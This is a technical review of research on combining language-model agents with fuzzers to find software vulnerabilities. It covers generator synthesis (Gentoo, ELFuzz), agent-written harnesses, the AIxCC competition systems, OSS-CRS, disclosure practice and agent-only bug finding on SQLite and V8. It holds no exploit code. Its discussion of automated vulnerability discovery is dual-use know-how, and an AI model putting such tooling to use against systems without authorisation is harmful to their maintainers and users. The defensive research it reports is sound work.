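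Suppose a fuzzer writes grammatical ChocoPy programs but picks random four-letter names. The chance that a class names an existing class as its parent is about 1 in 457,000 (26^4), and the chance that the method names match is the same. Both happen about once in 209 billion programs, which would take 26 years at 250 programs a second. If coverage feedback rewards the first match, the fuzzer needs fewer than a million tries, or about an hour.

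A generator can avoid this search by keeping a list of the classes it has written. Half the time, it could make a new class inherit from one on the list and redefine one of the inherited methods. In a quarter of those cases, it could also change the method's return type. One new class in eight would then take the branch without any feedback.

Changing the return type deliberately makes the program incorrect. A generator that produced only correct programs would never test how the compiler handles this mistake.

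### How Gentoo writes a generator

Gentoo gives a coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, the library's source code and a Java fuzzing tool called JQF. The agent has up to an hour to write a generator, try it in two-minute runs, inspect the inputs and revise the code. Vikram and Padhye tested three configurations:

- Gentoo-Base gives the agent no further guidance.
- Gentoo-S adds a ranking of the library's most important conditions, which a static analysis tool computes.
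- Gentoo-L has the agent read the source code and rank the conditions itself.

Gentoo-S and Gentoo-L also provide what the preprint calls predicate feedback. A predicate is a condition at which the program can go more than one way. For each outcome b, Gentoo-S computes a score:

dom(b) = |R(b) ∩ D(b)|.

R(b) is the set of code blocks that execution can reach after outcome b, and D(b) is the set it can reach only through b. The score measures how much code execution cannot reach until an input produces that outcome. After each trial run, the agent receives the number of saved inputs that produced each outcome.

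One predicate in the ChocoPy compiler compares the types on either side of a plus sign. In one run, 822 saved inputs reached it. Of these, 798 produced an outcome scored 10, and only 24 produced the outcome scored 40, which requires adding two lists whose elements have different types. An ordinary coverage report would mark both branches as covered, but the agent can see from the counts that its generator rarely produces the higher-scoring outcome.

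### Coverage compared with human-written generators

The experiment used seven Java libraries: the ChocoPy compiler, BCEL (which reads compiled Java classes), Bouncy Castle (cryptographic data), Closure and Rhino (JavaScript), Commons Compress (compressed files) and Gson (JSON). Each configuration made five attempts to write a generator for each library, and 101 of the 105 attempts produced one that compiled. Each generator ran for three hours, and Vikram and Padhye compared its branch coverage with that of a human-written generator from earlier research.

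At least one configuration did significantly better than the human-written generator on Closure, Commons Compress, Gson and Rhino. On Rhino, Gentoo-S covered 31% more branches. The agents had found rarely used JavaScript constructs in Rhino's source code and added them to their generators. The largest gain was 148% on Commons Compress, where the baseline was weak because the human-written generator produces purely random bytes.

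On ChocoPy, the best configuration was only 2% ahead. The human-written generator already keeps a list of declared classes and picks parent classes from it. It also draws names from a small pool, which makes accidental matches common. The agents' generators used a few fixed pairs of class names and rarely produced inheritance at all.

On BCEL, all three configurations covered 54% less than the human-written generator, which builds class files with BCEL's own functions. The agents had those functions in the source code, but their generators all assembled the files byte by byte instead, and BCEL's parser often rejected the results early.

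Predicate feedback seems to have made little difference to final coverage. Gentoo-Base had the highest coverage on three libraries, Gentoo-S on three and Gentoo-L on one, often by small margins. Coverage did rise from the first version of the generator to the last in 74% of runs with Gentoo-S or Gentoo-L, with median gains of 12% and 11% respectively. One revision for Commons Compress, in which the agent corrected a field whose value was too large for the data, raised coverage by 88%. The guided configurations cost about $5 more per generator.

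The preprint reports how coverage changed between versions only for Gentoo-S and Gentoo-L, so Gentoo-Base may have improved just as much by revising its generators without the feedback. The feedback can also mislead the agent. On Closure, three of five Gentoo-S runs ended with lower coverage than they began with. After seeing that no input had reached the top-ranked predicates, the agent simplified its generator so that more programs would compile, and the inputs became less varied.

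### The case against coverage feedback

*Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026), a survey, says that claims of better coverage must separate the model's contribution from that of the fuzzer's coverage guidance. Gentoo's experiment does this by running every generator both with random choices and with Zest, a coverage-guided method that records the generator's choices as a string of bytes, mutates the bytes, and keeps the strings that lead to new branches. Changing a byte might rename a class or add a method, but the resulting input still follows the generator's rules.

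| Generators | Average gain from coverage guidance | Libraries with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 40% | 7 of 7 |
| Gentoo-Base | −0.1% | 0 of 7 |
| Gentoo-S | 0.8% | 0 of 7 |
| Gentoo-L | 2.0% | 0 of 7 |

Vikram and Padhye conclude that a good generator makes coverage guidance largely unnecessary, and that improving generators may be more worthwhile than making mutation smarter. The results for Commons Compress support this. Guidance raised the coverage of the human-written generator by 229%, because the fuzzer gradually discovered the file header, the block markers and the compression tables. The agents had learned these from the source code, so their generators included them from the start.

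Some older generators also work without coverage feedback. Csmith, which writes C programs, and SQLancer, which writes database queries, have found many bugs that mutation-based fuzzers missed. But they took a lot of work to write. Csmith alone has tens of thousands of lines of code, while Gentoo's agents write a generator within an hour for about $13 or less.

*Typed Template Fuzzing* (Maltsis and Winterer, 2026) used a model to label the expressions in 54,720 existing test files with their types and the variables available at each point. Its fuzzer, Typos, replaces expressions with others of the same type, without using the model again or measuring coverage. In six months of testing compilers, interpreters and other programs, Typos found 128 new bugs, and developers have fixed 74 of them.

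In a six-hour test on the GCC compiler, Typos made 307,222 programs, 97% of them valid. Fuzz4All, which calls a model throughout the test, made 13,854, 35% of them valid.

Typos uses simpler feedback than coverage. It checks whether the tested program accepts each input and learns which replacements tend to produce valid inputs. When Maltsis and Winterer switched off this learning, the share of valid inputs fell from 91.5% to about 51%. They did not test whether adding coverage feedback would find more bugs.

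### Limits of the Gentoo result

Coverage guidance may still have an effect despite the lack of a significant gain. With five runs in each group, the usual two-sided version of the preprint's statistical test finds a significant gain only if guided runs beat unguided ones in at least 23 of the 25 pairings. Small gains were also harder to detect with the agents' generators than with the human-written ones. The same human-written generator ran all five times, so its results probably varied little, and even a 3% gain on ChocoPy was significant. The agents' five runs used five different generators, and the differences between them could easily hide a gain of that size.

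Commons Compress accounts for most of the 40% average gain. For the other six human-written generators, the gain averages about 8% or 9%, which would be easier to miss.

Zest is also only one form of coverage guidance. It changes how often each kind of input appears, but it can't produce an input that the generator couldn't have made by chance. It mutates the bytes that determine the generator's choices, and changing an early byte can alter every later choice, which makes it hard to improve an input in small steps. Jazzer and AFL++ mutate the finished input instead. They break its format more often, but they can produce inputs that the generator's author didn't think of.

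The preprint measures branch coverage and doesn't count bugs. BCEL shows how far coverage and the ability to trigger a vulnerability can differ. The agents' generators did worst on this library, yet Gondar's GPT-5 version triggered the BCEL vulnerability in its own benchmark, which requires a valid class file. High coverage takes a wide variety of class files, while triggering a vulnerability can take just one. (The two systems also used different models and had different tasks.)

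All seven targets are Java libraries, and all the agents used the same model, which may have seen the libraries' code in training. Maltsis and Winterer cite a later conference version as *Predicate-Guide Synthesis of Input Generators via Gentoo*, a title that omits the preprint's "Generators Are All You Need".

### Why Gondar still needed its fuzzer

The Gentoo and Gondar experiments measured different things, so Gentoo's result does not necessarily conflict with the seven vulnerabilities that Fleischer and colleagues found only when Gondar's agents and fuzzer worked together.

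Gondar's agents write individual inputs and rely on Jazzer to try variations of them. A generator already makes random choices that vary the inputs it produces, so it needs a fuzzer less to vary them.

Gondar's experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of coverage feedback. Jazzer uses it for most of the test, except in the short fuzzing stage after the agent's attempts, and Fleischer and colleagues never ran the whole system without it. The seven vulnerabilities show that a fuzzer can add to what agents find, but not how much of that depends on coverage feedback.

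The results do not conflict, because Gentoo did not test whether fuzzers still help to find vulnerabilities, and Gondar did not test whether coverage feedback was responsible for the seven.

Coverage feedback can also help when a model writes tests throughout the run. *FunFuzz* (2026) describes a system that scores test programs by how much new code they cover. Using these scores increased coverage by 25,933 lines in the G++ compiler and 47,888 in Clang. A model called repeatedly needs some indication of what to try next, but a finished generator can use one only if something revises the generator or steers its choices.

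### ELFuzz

*ELFuzz*, by Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin, uses coverage to improve the generators themselves. It starts with a generator that writes random text and revises it over 50 rounds. In each round, a language model produces 200 altered versions by rewriting some lines, completing a shortened program or joining parts of two generators. Ten survive to the next round. The model is CodeLlama-13B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

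ELFuzz chooses survivors by which code they cover, not just how much. A generator that covers 60 branches no other generator reaches may be worth more than one that covers 100 familiar ones. If V is the set of candidates and C(F) is the code that generator F covers, ELFuzz looks for the ten that together cover the most:

E = arg max |⋃ C(F)|, where the union runs over the generators F in S, and S is any ten members of V.

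Finding the exact answer would take too long, so ELFuzz uses an approximation.

When Chen and colleagues instead kept the ten generators with the highest individual coverage, the inputs from the final generators covered 6.6% to 62.5% less code. Both versions used coverage to select generators, so the experiment shows the value of the original selection method but not what would happen without coverage feedback. Gentoo-S and Gentoo-L also use coverage data to improve their generators, so part of the evidence against coverage feedback during testing comes from generators already improved with it.

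To test ELFuzz, Chen and colleagues ran its generators for ten minutes on each of seven programs, then gave the inputs to AFL++ as seeds for 24 hours of fuzzing. Before AFL++ began, the inputs covered up to 434.8% more code than those of the next-best tool, with the largest gain on cvc5, which solves logical formulas. The lead lasted on cvc5, SQLite and the image library librsvg, but AFL++ gradually reached similar coverage with other tools' seeds on the two programs with the simplest formats, JSON and regular expressions.

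ELFuzz's seeds also led AFL++ to trigger up to 216.7% more bugs, but these bugs were artificial. Chen and colleagues had put 4,052 of them into three programs with a tool that undoes security fixes. These bugs are easy to count because the program prints a bug's number when an input triggers it. But each program contains hundreds or thousands of them, so a fuzzer that covers more code will almost inevitably trigger more. The result is weaker evidence that the seeds help find the few vulnerabilities that remain in a well-tested program.

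ELFuzz missed 16 of the bugs that other tools triggered, six of them because its generators never produced a necessary feature, such as Python's match statement.

In a separate test on the current version of cvc5, 30 copies of AFL++ ran for 14 days with ELFuzz's seeds and found five real bugs, two of which the developers had already fixed. No other tool was tested this way, so the test doesn't show how many of the five bugs depended on ELFuzz.

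Writing the generators also takes time, which the fuzzing results leave out. On CPython, the standard Python interpreter, AFL++ with ELFuzz's seeds took 39 minutes to trigger three-quarters of its final number of bugs. With the next-best seeds, it took 284 minutes to trigger that many. But ELFuzz had already spent 55.5 hours producing the generator, which is worthwhile only if the tester uses the generator for a long time or on later versions of the program.

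### Harnesses written by agents

A generator can only test code that its harness calls. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harness for the compression library zlib that calls the main compression function but never the one that sets an optional file header. No input to that harness can reach the code that handles the header's extra data.

In *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing*, Nils Loose and colleagues divide harness writing among five agents. One studies the target function, one writes the harness, and one repairs compilation errors. After a trial run, a fourth reads the code that the fuzzer missed and decides whether further changes are worthwhile. If they are, the fifth revises the harness.

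The system records coverage only while the chosen function is running. Otherwise, an agent could raise its score by calling unrelated functions.

Loose and colleagues tested the system on seven functions in six Java libraries that already had harnesses in OSS-Fuzz. The new harnesses achieved a median of 26% more coverage than the existing ones, counting only coverage recorded while the chosen function ran. This measure favours the new harnesses because the agents were trying to increase it. Across the libraries' code as a whole, the median gain was 6%.

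The clearest gain was on ANTLR4, a tool for building parsers. Its existing harness builds a grammar from the fuzzer's input and then passes the grammar to a second function. The harness covered none of that second function, apparently because building the grammar failed every time. The agents' harness reached it by supplying input from which a grammar could be built. Both runs stopped after 30 minutes because Jazzer timed out, but the difference was already clear.

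The new harnesses also exposed three previously unknown bugs, two in a library that reads command-line options and one in an HTML parser. All three were unhandled Java exceptions, and none involved the kind of sink that Gondar targets.

A faulty harness can also produce false alarms. Lyu and colleagues describe one that allocated memory for one image layout but sometimes specified a different layout when calling the video library libaom. The crash occurred deep inside libaom, and an earlier tool mistakenly reported it as a memory error in the library. FuzzAgent detects such mistakes by inspecting the program's objects when it crashes. Across 20 C and C++ libraries, 102 of its 128 candidate bugs were new bugs in the libraries themselves, and maintainers had acknowledged or fixed 90 of them.

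## The AIxCC competition and later use on open-source projects

In most experiments so far, people tested their own tools on programs they chose themselves. AIxCC provides a check on those results because DARPA and its contractors chose the programs, planted the vulnerabilities and scored the entries. The seven systems in the 2025 final combined models and fuzzers in different ways, which allows a rough comparison of designs.

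### The rules of the final

The contest began in 2023 with 42 teams, and a semifinal in 2024 cut them to seven. In the final, the teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. According to *ATLANTIS*, they could use the internet only for setup and to reach approved language models. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on model calls.

Zhang and colleagues give the fullest account of the final. They report that the organisers turned 24 open-source projects, ranging from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code, into 48 scored challenges, each with working harnesses. The challenges contained 63 known vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The organisers wrote most of these by hand, modelling them on past flaws, so that language models could not have seen them in training. A few were genuine flaws that turned up while the organisers were preparing the challenges.

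In 16 challenges, a system had 12 hours to search a whole project. In the other 32, it had six hours to find vulnerabilities introduced by a recent code change. The changes that contained a planted vulnerability were 163 to 1,407 lines long, so a system that could read code had far less to search than a whole project.

To score, an input had to crash the program, set off a bug detector, or exceed any time limit the organisers had set. In challenges based on a code change, the vulnerability also had to be new, so an input that crashed the old version too scored nothing. An accepted input earned two points if the system sent it immediately and one if it sent it at the deadline. A second input for the same vulnerability didn't count as an error, so every team immediately submitted anything that looked new.

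Systems could also submit patches (3 to 6 points), judge whether warnings from other tools were correct (0.5 to 1 point), and link findings that concerned the same vulnerability (up to 7 points, or as many lost if the link was wrong). The score for a challenge was

score = A × (inputs + patches + warnings + links),

where A fell as the share of wrong submissions rose. A system that was right half the time lost 6% of its points, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. These figures fit the formula A = 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of correct submissions. At 90% accuracy the loss is only one point in 10,000.

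Triggering inputs accounted for a small part of the total score. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, only 79.6 of them from inputs. The final ranking is therefore a poor measure of which system was best at triggering vulnerabilities.

### How the seven systems combined models and fuzzers

Five teams ran two pipelines in parallel. One used fuzzing, usually with models writing seeds. In the other, agents studied the code and wrote inputs meant to trigger a vulnerability directly. The other two teams' systems, BugBuster and Lacrosse, used only fuzzing to produce triggering inputs.

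All five teams with both pipelines passed the agents' inputs to their fuzzers, including the failed ones, in the hope that mutation would turn them into inputs that triggered a vulnerability. Only Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell (the entry from the academic team Shellphish) also passed information from the fuzzers to the agents, such as which code the fuzzer had covered or which inputs had reached a suspicious place without triggering anything. These three also divided the work between two agents, as Gondar does.

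Team Atlanta built its system, Atlantis, on the idea that any method is worth including if it finds something the others miss. For C programs, Atlantis ran several fuzzers at once, merged their seeds and gave the useful ones back to all of them. A separate component for both C and Java produced inputs in six ways, from plain fuzzing to agents that read the code. The team varied how much each method depended on language models so that the system would keep working if the money ran out or a model became unavailable.

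The same component also used language-model agents to steer its fuzzer by marking the lines that an input would have to execute to reach a suspected bug. Half the time, the fuzzer favoured seeds that executed more of these lines. A quarter of the time, it chose any seed that had executed at least one of them. The rest of the time, it chose at random, because the agents might have marked the wrong lines.

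RoboDuck, from the security company Theori, relied mainly on agents. It worked from a list of suspected bugs produced by models and a conventional code-analysis tool. It chose which ones to pursue using the probability that the model assigned to its own verdict, a measure of confidence that takes little compute. Agents then tried to write an input that would trigger each remaining suspected bug. RoboDuck also ran fuzzers, and its models wrote seeds to get the fuzzers past code where they were stuck.

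BugBuster, from the academic team 42-b3yond-6ug, prioritized fuzzing. It used language models to write seeds, but no agent tried to trigger a vulnerability. The team preferred simple, stable tools and a form of directed fuzzing that measures coverage only in code that leads to a sink.

The first version of FuzzingBrain had a simpler architecture than most other teams' systems. It had 23 strategies for prompting models, each in its own script, and models had written more than 90% of its code. It ran many copies of ordinary fuzzers that didn't share seeds, whereas every other team's fuzzers did.

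### Results by system

The table combines the vulnerability counts in *ATLANTIS* with the scores and spending that Zhang and colleagues report. The counts can include previously unknown vulnerabilities, which also earned points.

| System | Vulnerabilities triggered | Points for C inputs | Points for Java inputs | Final score | Spent on models | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 43 | 52.6 | 27.0 | 392.8 | $29,400 | $103,300 |
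| Buttercup | 28 | 31.0 | 21.3 | 219.4 | $21,100 | $39,600 |
| RoboDuck | 34 | 22.7 | 31.6 | 210.7 | $11,500 | $31,800 |
| FuzzingBrain | 28 | 22.6 | 29.7 | 153.7 | $12,200 | $75,400 |
| Artiphishell | 28 | 31.4 | 16.5 | 135.9 | $2,900 | $57,800 |
| BugBuster | 41 | 49.1 | 21.1 | 105.0 | $1,100 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 9.6 | $600 | $7,800 |

BugBuster came sixth, but it triggered almost as many vulnerabilities as the winner and spent about a twenty-seventh as much on models for finding and patching vulnerabilities. It lost most of its patch points because of a fault in the code that submitted its patches.

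In C, BugBuster's fuzzing earned nearly as many points as Atlantis and more than twice as many as RoboDuck. In Java, RoboDuck earned the most points and BugBuster earned about a third fewer. This agrees with the earlier evidence that triggering Java vulnerabilities depends more on inputs with the right meaning, which agents are better at producing.

Software failures distort the comparison, though. RoboDuck stopped scoring after the fourth of the final's seven phases, and the later phases contained many of the C vulnerabilities that fuzzers find easily. Atlantis failed without warning on every challenge in Apache POI, a library for office documents, which held seven of the 23 Java vulnerabilities. Without these failures, RoboDuck would probably have done better in C and Atlantis in Java.

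### What fuzzing could find without models

The logs teams sent to the organisers were too incomplete to trace each discovery to a method, so Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same challenges and looked at which vulnerabilities it missed. They ran it three times and counted a vulnerability as found if any run triggered it.

Fuzzing alone triggered 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities: 30 of the 40 in C, but only four of the 23 in Java. Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for the difference. Java inputs had to meet more semantic conditions, many of the Java flaws caused a hang or exhausted memory instead of a crash, and the Java projects came with worse seeds. The C results were also better partly because the organisers had put easy vulnerabilities in three large groups of challenges to test whether systems could patch flaws and recognise duplicates.

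The competing systems triggered 22 vulnerabilities that fuzzing alone had missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Every system except Lacrosse triggered at least 7 of these, and one triggered 16. Triggering some of them required a valid PDF file with an embedded form, or a spreadsheet with particular contents. For others, the input had to get past a regular expression, a compression step or an arithmetic condition that gave a fuzzer no feedback on how close it was to succeeding.

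Fifteen of the 22 came from challenges that showed the system a code change. A model can read a few hundred changed lines and work out what input would expose the mistake. Atlantis and BugBuster also had directed fuzzers for targeting the changed code, but in these challenges, at least one system without directed fuzzing also found every vulnerability they found.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the 22 mainly to the models. FuzzingBrain's results are the best support for this. It entered the contest with no seed collection, didn't use models to write seeds for its fuzzers, and didn't improve the fuzzers. It still triggered at least seven vulnerabilities that ordinary fuzzing had missed, and the only obvious explanation is that its models produced the triggering inputs.

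BugBuster also triggered at least seven of the 22, although it had no agent for writing triggering inputs. Its models wrote some of its seeds, and the team had collected others beforehand, as had four other teams. The rerun used only the standard setup. For some of the 22, better seeds may therefore have mattered more than a model that understood the code. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that longer fuzzing, another fuzzer or a team's private seeds could have raised the total of 34.

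That leaves seven vulnerabilities that neither the rerun nor any team triggered. Two were the curl vulnerabilities behind several encryption or encoding steps, and FuzzingBrain V2 later triggered both. The other five belonged to the PDFBox harness on which fuzzers kept hitting the same early hang. Zhang and colleagues point out that no system tried temporarily fixing that hang to test the code beyond it.

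### Which parts of Atlantis produced its inputs

*ATLANTIS* traces the 118 inputs that passed the checks during the contest to the components that produced them. The counts come from the system's own logs, but an unstable server cut some of those logs short.

| Part of Atlantis | Accepted inputs |
|---|---|
| Plain fuzzing with the supplied harnesses | 58 |
| Seeds supplied with the challenges | 9 |
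| Fuzzing with concolic execution | 2 |
| Model-written descriptions of the input format | 8 |
| Agents that look for bugs and write inputs | 7 |
| Model-written dictionaries for each function | 0 |
| Separate component for C | 18 |
| Separate component for Java | 15 |
| Unknown | 1 |

Plain fuzzing and supplied seeds account for 67 of the 118 inputs (57%). The nine supplied seeds triggered vulnerabilities without any mutation. The two methods in the shared component that relied most on models account for 15 inputs, although Team Atlanta gave that component the largest share of its model budget.

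These figures don't measure how many vulnerabilities each component found. Team Atlanta received credit for 43 vulnerabilities, so many of the 118 inputs must have triggered the same ones. Two C harnesses alone accounted for 31 of the inputs. The log also records only the component that produced the final input, so if an agent wrote a seed that was nearly right and the fuzzer changed one byte, the input was credited to the fuzzer. The team reports that its components often helped each other this way in earlier rounds, but the published counts don't show how often this happened in the final.

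For Java, by contrast, the separate component that included the early version of Gondar produced 15 of the 23 accepted inputs in these logs. That component also ran Jazzer, so not all 15 came from agents.

### Reliability and the final ranking

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to reliability. Atlantis kept scoring through all seven phases, while three other systems broke down partway. Two of them, Buttercup and RoboDuck, most likely failed because of a challenge based on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. Its 47 compiled harnesses took up about 20.9 GB each, roughly a terabyte in all, which may have filled the two systems' disks. Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered. Its team reported that the system produced over 1,200 inputs, all for the same vulnerability.

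Penalties for incorrect submissions also moved RoboDuck from second place to third. Only 62% of its inputs and 32% of its patches were correct, which lowered its score by 16.3 points.

The same kind of problem explains many missed vulnerabilities. For example, the overflow planted in the video decoder dav1d shows up only with a particular bug detector. Several teams included that detector, but only Buttercup handled the case correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system reliably running ordinary fuzzing and a basic patching agent could have finished in the top three.

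That conclusion about the score depends on the competition's rules. If the organisers had awarded points only for vulnerabilities that ordinary fuzzing can't trigger, reliability would still have mattered, but a system without language models would have scored few points, if any.

### Limits of the competition as evidence

The seven systems differed in their models, fuzzers, budgets and engineering, and each ran only once, so the contest can't show whether Atlantis gained anything by passing fuzzers' inputs back to its agents. Artiphishell also did this and triggered 28 vulnerabilities, but Buttercup and FuzzingBrain each triggered 28 without it. Isolating the effect would require running the same system with and without the exchange, and Zhang and colleagues say such experiments were beyond the scope of their paper.

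The challenges also differed from ordinary security work. Every system started with the information that most challenges contained at least one vulnerability that a supplied harness could reach. A few of the planted flaws were back doors like those in hacking puzzles, labelled with the word "flag". A model reading the source code could find these far more easily than a programming mistake.

The analysis isn't fully independent either. Its authors include members of Team Atlanta, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse, along with staff of Kudu Dynamics, the company that ran the competition, and a gift from Team Atlanta helped fund the analysis. At least two people checked each system's code, and all seven teams received drafts, although only three confirmed the descriptions. The paper's main finding is that success came at least as much from sound engineering as from better methods, which isn't very flattering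 to the winner.

### Previously unknown vulnerabilities

In ten projects, the teams also found 25 vulnerabilities that the organisers had not planted and did not know about, and the systems produced working patches for 12 of them. Finding these vulnerabilities is better evidence of practical value than finding the planted ones, because nobody had designed them to be found.

The early version of Gondar found three of these, in HertzBeat, a monitoring system; Healthcare Data Harmonization, which converts medical records; and PDFBox. It also triggered seven planted vulnerabilities, which Fleischer and colleagues list as four path traversals, two command injections and one injection of another type.

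Gondar triggered seven of the 23 Java vulnerabilities, but it could have triggered only ten. Of the other 13, seven were in Apache POI, where Atlantis had failed altogether, and six were the hangs and memory failures in PDFBox, which don't involve the kind of sink that Gondar looks for.

This result is a useful check on Gondar's benchmark, since the team had no say in the final's challenges. But it is less informative about the method, because the early version found sinks less systematically than the published one and worked inside a much larger system with other fuzzers and agents. Fleischer and colleagues don't say how many of the ten vulnerabilities needed the fuzzer, the agents or both.

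### OSS-CRS

All seven teams published their code after the final, but hardly anyone else could use it. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found that every system still targeted the competition's cloud environment, which the organisers had shut down. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage. Some teams later released versions that run on one machine, but combining one system's fuzzer with another's agents still required rewriting one of them.

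Members of Team Atlanta built OSS-CRS, a framework that runs such systems on an ordinary computer against any project that OSS-Fuzz supports. Each system gets a fixed number of processor cores, a memory limit and a budget for model calls. Systems can share seeds, triggering inputs and patches through a common folder, and the framework removes exact duplicates. A fuzzer from one team could therefore use seeds that another team's agent wrote. Chin and colleagues show that this sharing works, but they have not yet measured whether combined systems find more than a single system does.

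Moving each of Atlantis's three bug-finding parts to the framework took between one and about four days of work. The team left out concolic execution, which had caused trouble with many projects and contributed little in the final.

Chin and colleagues then ran the converted Atlantis on eight open-source projects, giving each 24 hours, 16 processor cores and up to $50 in model calls. It found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them severe. When the paper appeared, maintainers had fixed three bugs, confirmed one and not responded about the other six. At the cloud prices in the Gondar paper, computing for all eight projects would cost about $158, bringing the total to at most $558, or $56 per bug. In the final, Atlantis cost about $2,400 per vulnerability triggered, but that figure includes patching.

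The eight projects ranged from those new to OSS-Fuzz to those it had tested for years. Chin and colleagues don't say which projects contained the ten bugs, and they report no run of an ordinary fuzzer on the same projects. In a project that had barely been fuzzed before, a day of libFuzzer might have found some of the same bugs for only the cost of computing. Most of the ten were memory errors in C, the type that fuzzers find best. Others involved faulty number conversions or checks on data formats, so it is less clear that fuzzing alone would have found them.

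In April 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, took on OSS-CRS as a project. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, reports that Team Atlanta had by then used it to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP, the boot loader U-Boot, the caching system memcached and the database Apache Ignite 3. The total probably includes the ten from the paper. Diecks gives no breakdown by severity or method, and doesn't say how many the maintainers had confirmed.

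Gondar is available in OSS-CRS as a separate tool for Java. Fleischer and colleagues report that it has found a path traversal vulnerability in a widely used Java database. The maintainer has confirmed the vulnerability and is fixing it. Gondar and its predecessor have now found four previously unknown vulnerabilities. These finds show that the method works outside its benchmark, but nobody can work out how often it succeeds without knowing how many projects the team tested and for how long.

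### Disclosure and the work left to maintainers

Kudu Dynamics and two security organisations, OSTIF and ADALogics, privately told maintainers about the previously unknown vulnerabilities found in the final. Zhang and colleagues say they keep the details secret until a fix is out or 90 days have passed. Chin and colleagues wait 30 days after a fix before describing a bug. Fleischer and colleagues did not name the Java database, and they sent maintainers of the projects from the final a candidate patch with each report.

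Candidate patches matter because maintainers have limited time. Chin and colleagues recall that curl closed its bug bounty programme after people flooded it with unconfirmed, AI-written reports. The maintainers of FFmpeg, a video library, complained that even Google's valid reports came without patches.

A triggering input largely solves the first problem, because the maintainer can run it and see the bug detector report an error. A model that only describes a suspected flaw doesn't provide this check. The input still doesn't prove that the flaw matters in real use.

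Patches are less reliable. Diecks describes a manual review of 630 AI-written patches, in which 20% to 40% were wrong although they had passed every automatic check. In later tests on the vulnerabilities from the final, Zhang and colleagues found similar faults in patches by Claude Code and by one of Atlantis's patching agents. Some of these patches stopped a program from hanging by limiting how many times a loop could run, without correcting the mistake that made it endless. OpenSSF therefore plans to have people check reports and patches before they reach maintainers, and Chin and colleagues reviewed all of theirs by hand. This review limits how many findings such tools can usefully produce, even if each one costs less to produce.

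### What the teams released and what they held back

Anyone can download the seven finalists' systems, OSS-CRS and the published version of Gondar. But the researchers leave unrepaired vulnerabilities out of their publications, and DARPA has not yet approved parts of the competition's records for release.

Withholding individual vulnerabilities protects the affected projects, but attackers can still run the same tools on other programs. Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers could also adapt the systems to write working exploits, or use the competition's data in real attacks before patches reach users. They cite no case of either. In favour of release, they argue that defenders can use the tools to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, which is also the reasoning behind OSS-Fuzz.

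Defenders have some advantages. They already have harnesses, can test each change before it ships, and need only a triggering input, while an attacker must also turn that input into an attack on a live system. But the argument also depends on how quickly maintainers fix what the tools find. In the OSS-CRS test, six of the ten reports had received no reply when the paper appeared.

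## Agents working without a fuzzer

RoboDuck relied mainly on agents in the AIxCC final, and models have improved a great deal since. A strong enough agent might not need a fuzzer. It can read a program, pick a suspicious function, work out what would make the function fail, and write one test instead of running millions of inputs.

An agent can also look for faults that no detector reports. Suppose a library rounds numbers by adding a half and dropping the fraction. Computers store such numbers with limited precision, so for a number very slightly below one half, the sum can come out as exactly one, and the library returns 1 instead of 0. The program doesn't crash, but a reader who knows how rounding should work can spot the mistake in the code.

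Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). SC Media's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that the model had fuzzers among its tools, so it could have used one. Anthropic later had its Mythos model scan over 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 potential vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic and six security firms reviewed 1,752 of the more serious ones and confirmed over 90% as valid.

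These totals don't show how many of the same flaws a fuzzer would have found. That takes a comparison on the same code.

### A first comparison on SQLite

In 2024, Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown vulnerabilities, used an agent called Big Sleep to look for flaws in the SQLite database. The team had developed the agent with Google DeepMind, using the model Gemini 1.5 Pro. It gave the agent recent changes to SQLite and asked it to look for related mistakes that the developers might have missed. The agent found a function that used a special negative value as a position in an array, which made the program write to the wrong place in memory. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release.

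Existing fuzzing had missed the flaw partly because of its harnesses. The OSS-Fuzz harness left out the extension that contained the faulty function, and another harness contained an older version of the function without the mistake. So the team ran AFL on the right program, with seeds that included the necessary keywords, but AFL did not find the flaw in 150 CPU-hours.

The BigSleep team's test of AFL was small. It used 150 CPU-hours, which would cost about $8 at the cloud prices in the Gondar paper. The team noted that AFL is poorly suited to text formats such as database queries, and concluded that a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably be at least as effective as BigSleep.

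### BigSleep and Fuzzilli on V8

In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared BigSleep with Fuzzilli, a coverage-guided fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs. The target was V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly, a compact format for compiled programs. Groß knows Fuzzilli well, as first author of *FUZZILLI* (Groß, Koch and colleagues, 2023).

Google uses both Fuzzilli and BigSleep to check new V8 code. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and usually picks up a change within a few hours. BigSleep runs once a day, reviews the new changes and writes a test for any bug it finds. Both send their findings to the same system, which sorts crashes and files bug reports. Groß counted the reports from April to September 2026.

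| Reports counted | BigSleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 45 | 37 |

The lead changes twice. Many of BigSleep's early reports concerned faulty configuration, such as a mechanism that did not yet block unsafe settings properly. These faults were real but had little effect on security, so counting only vulnerabilities excluded most of them.

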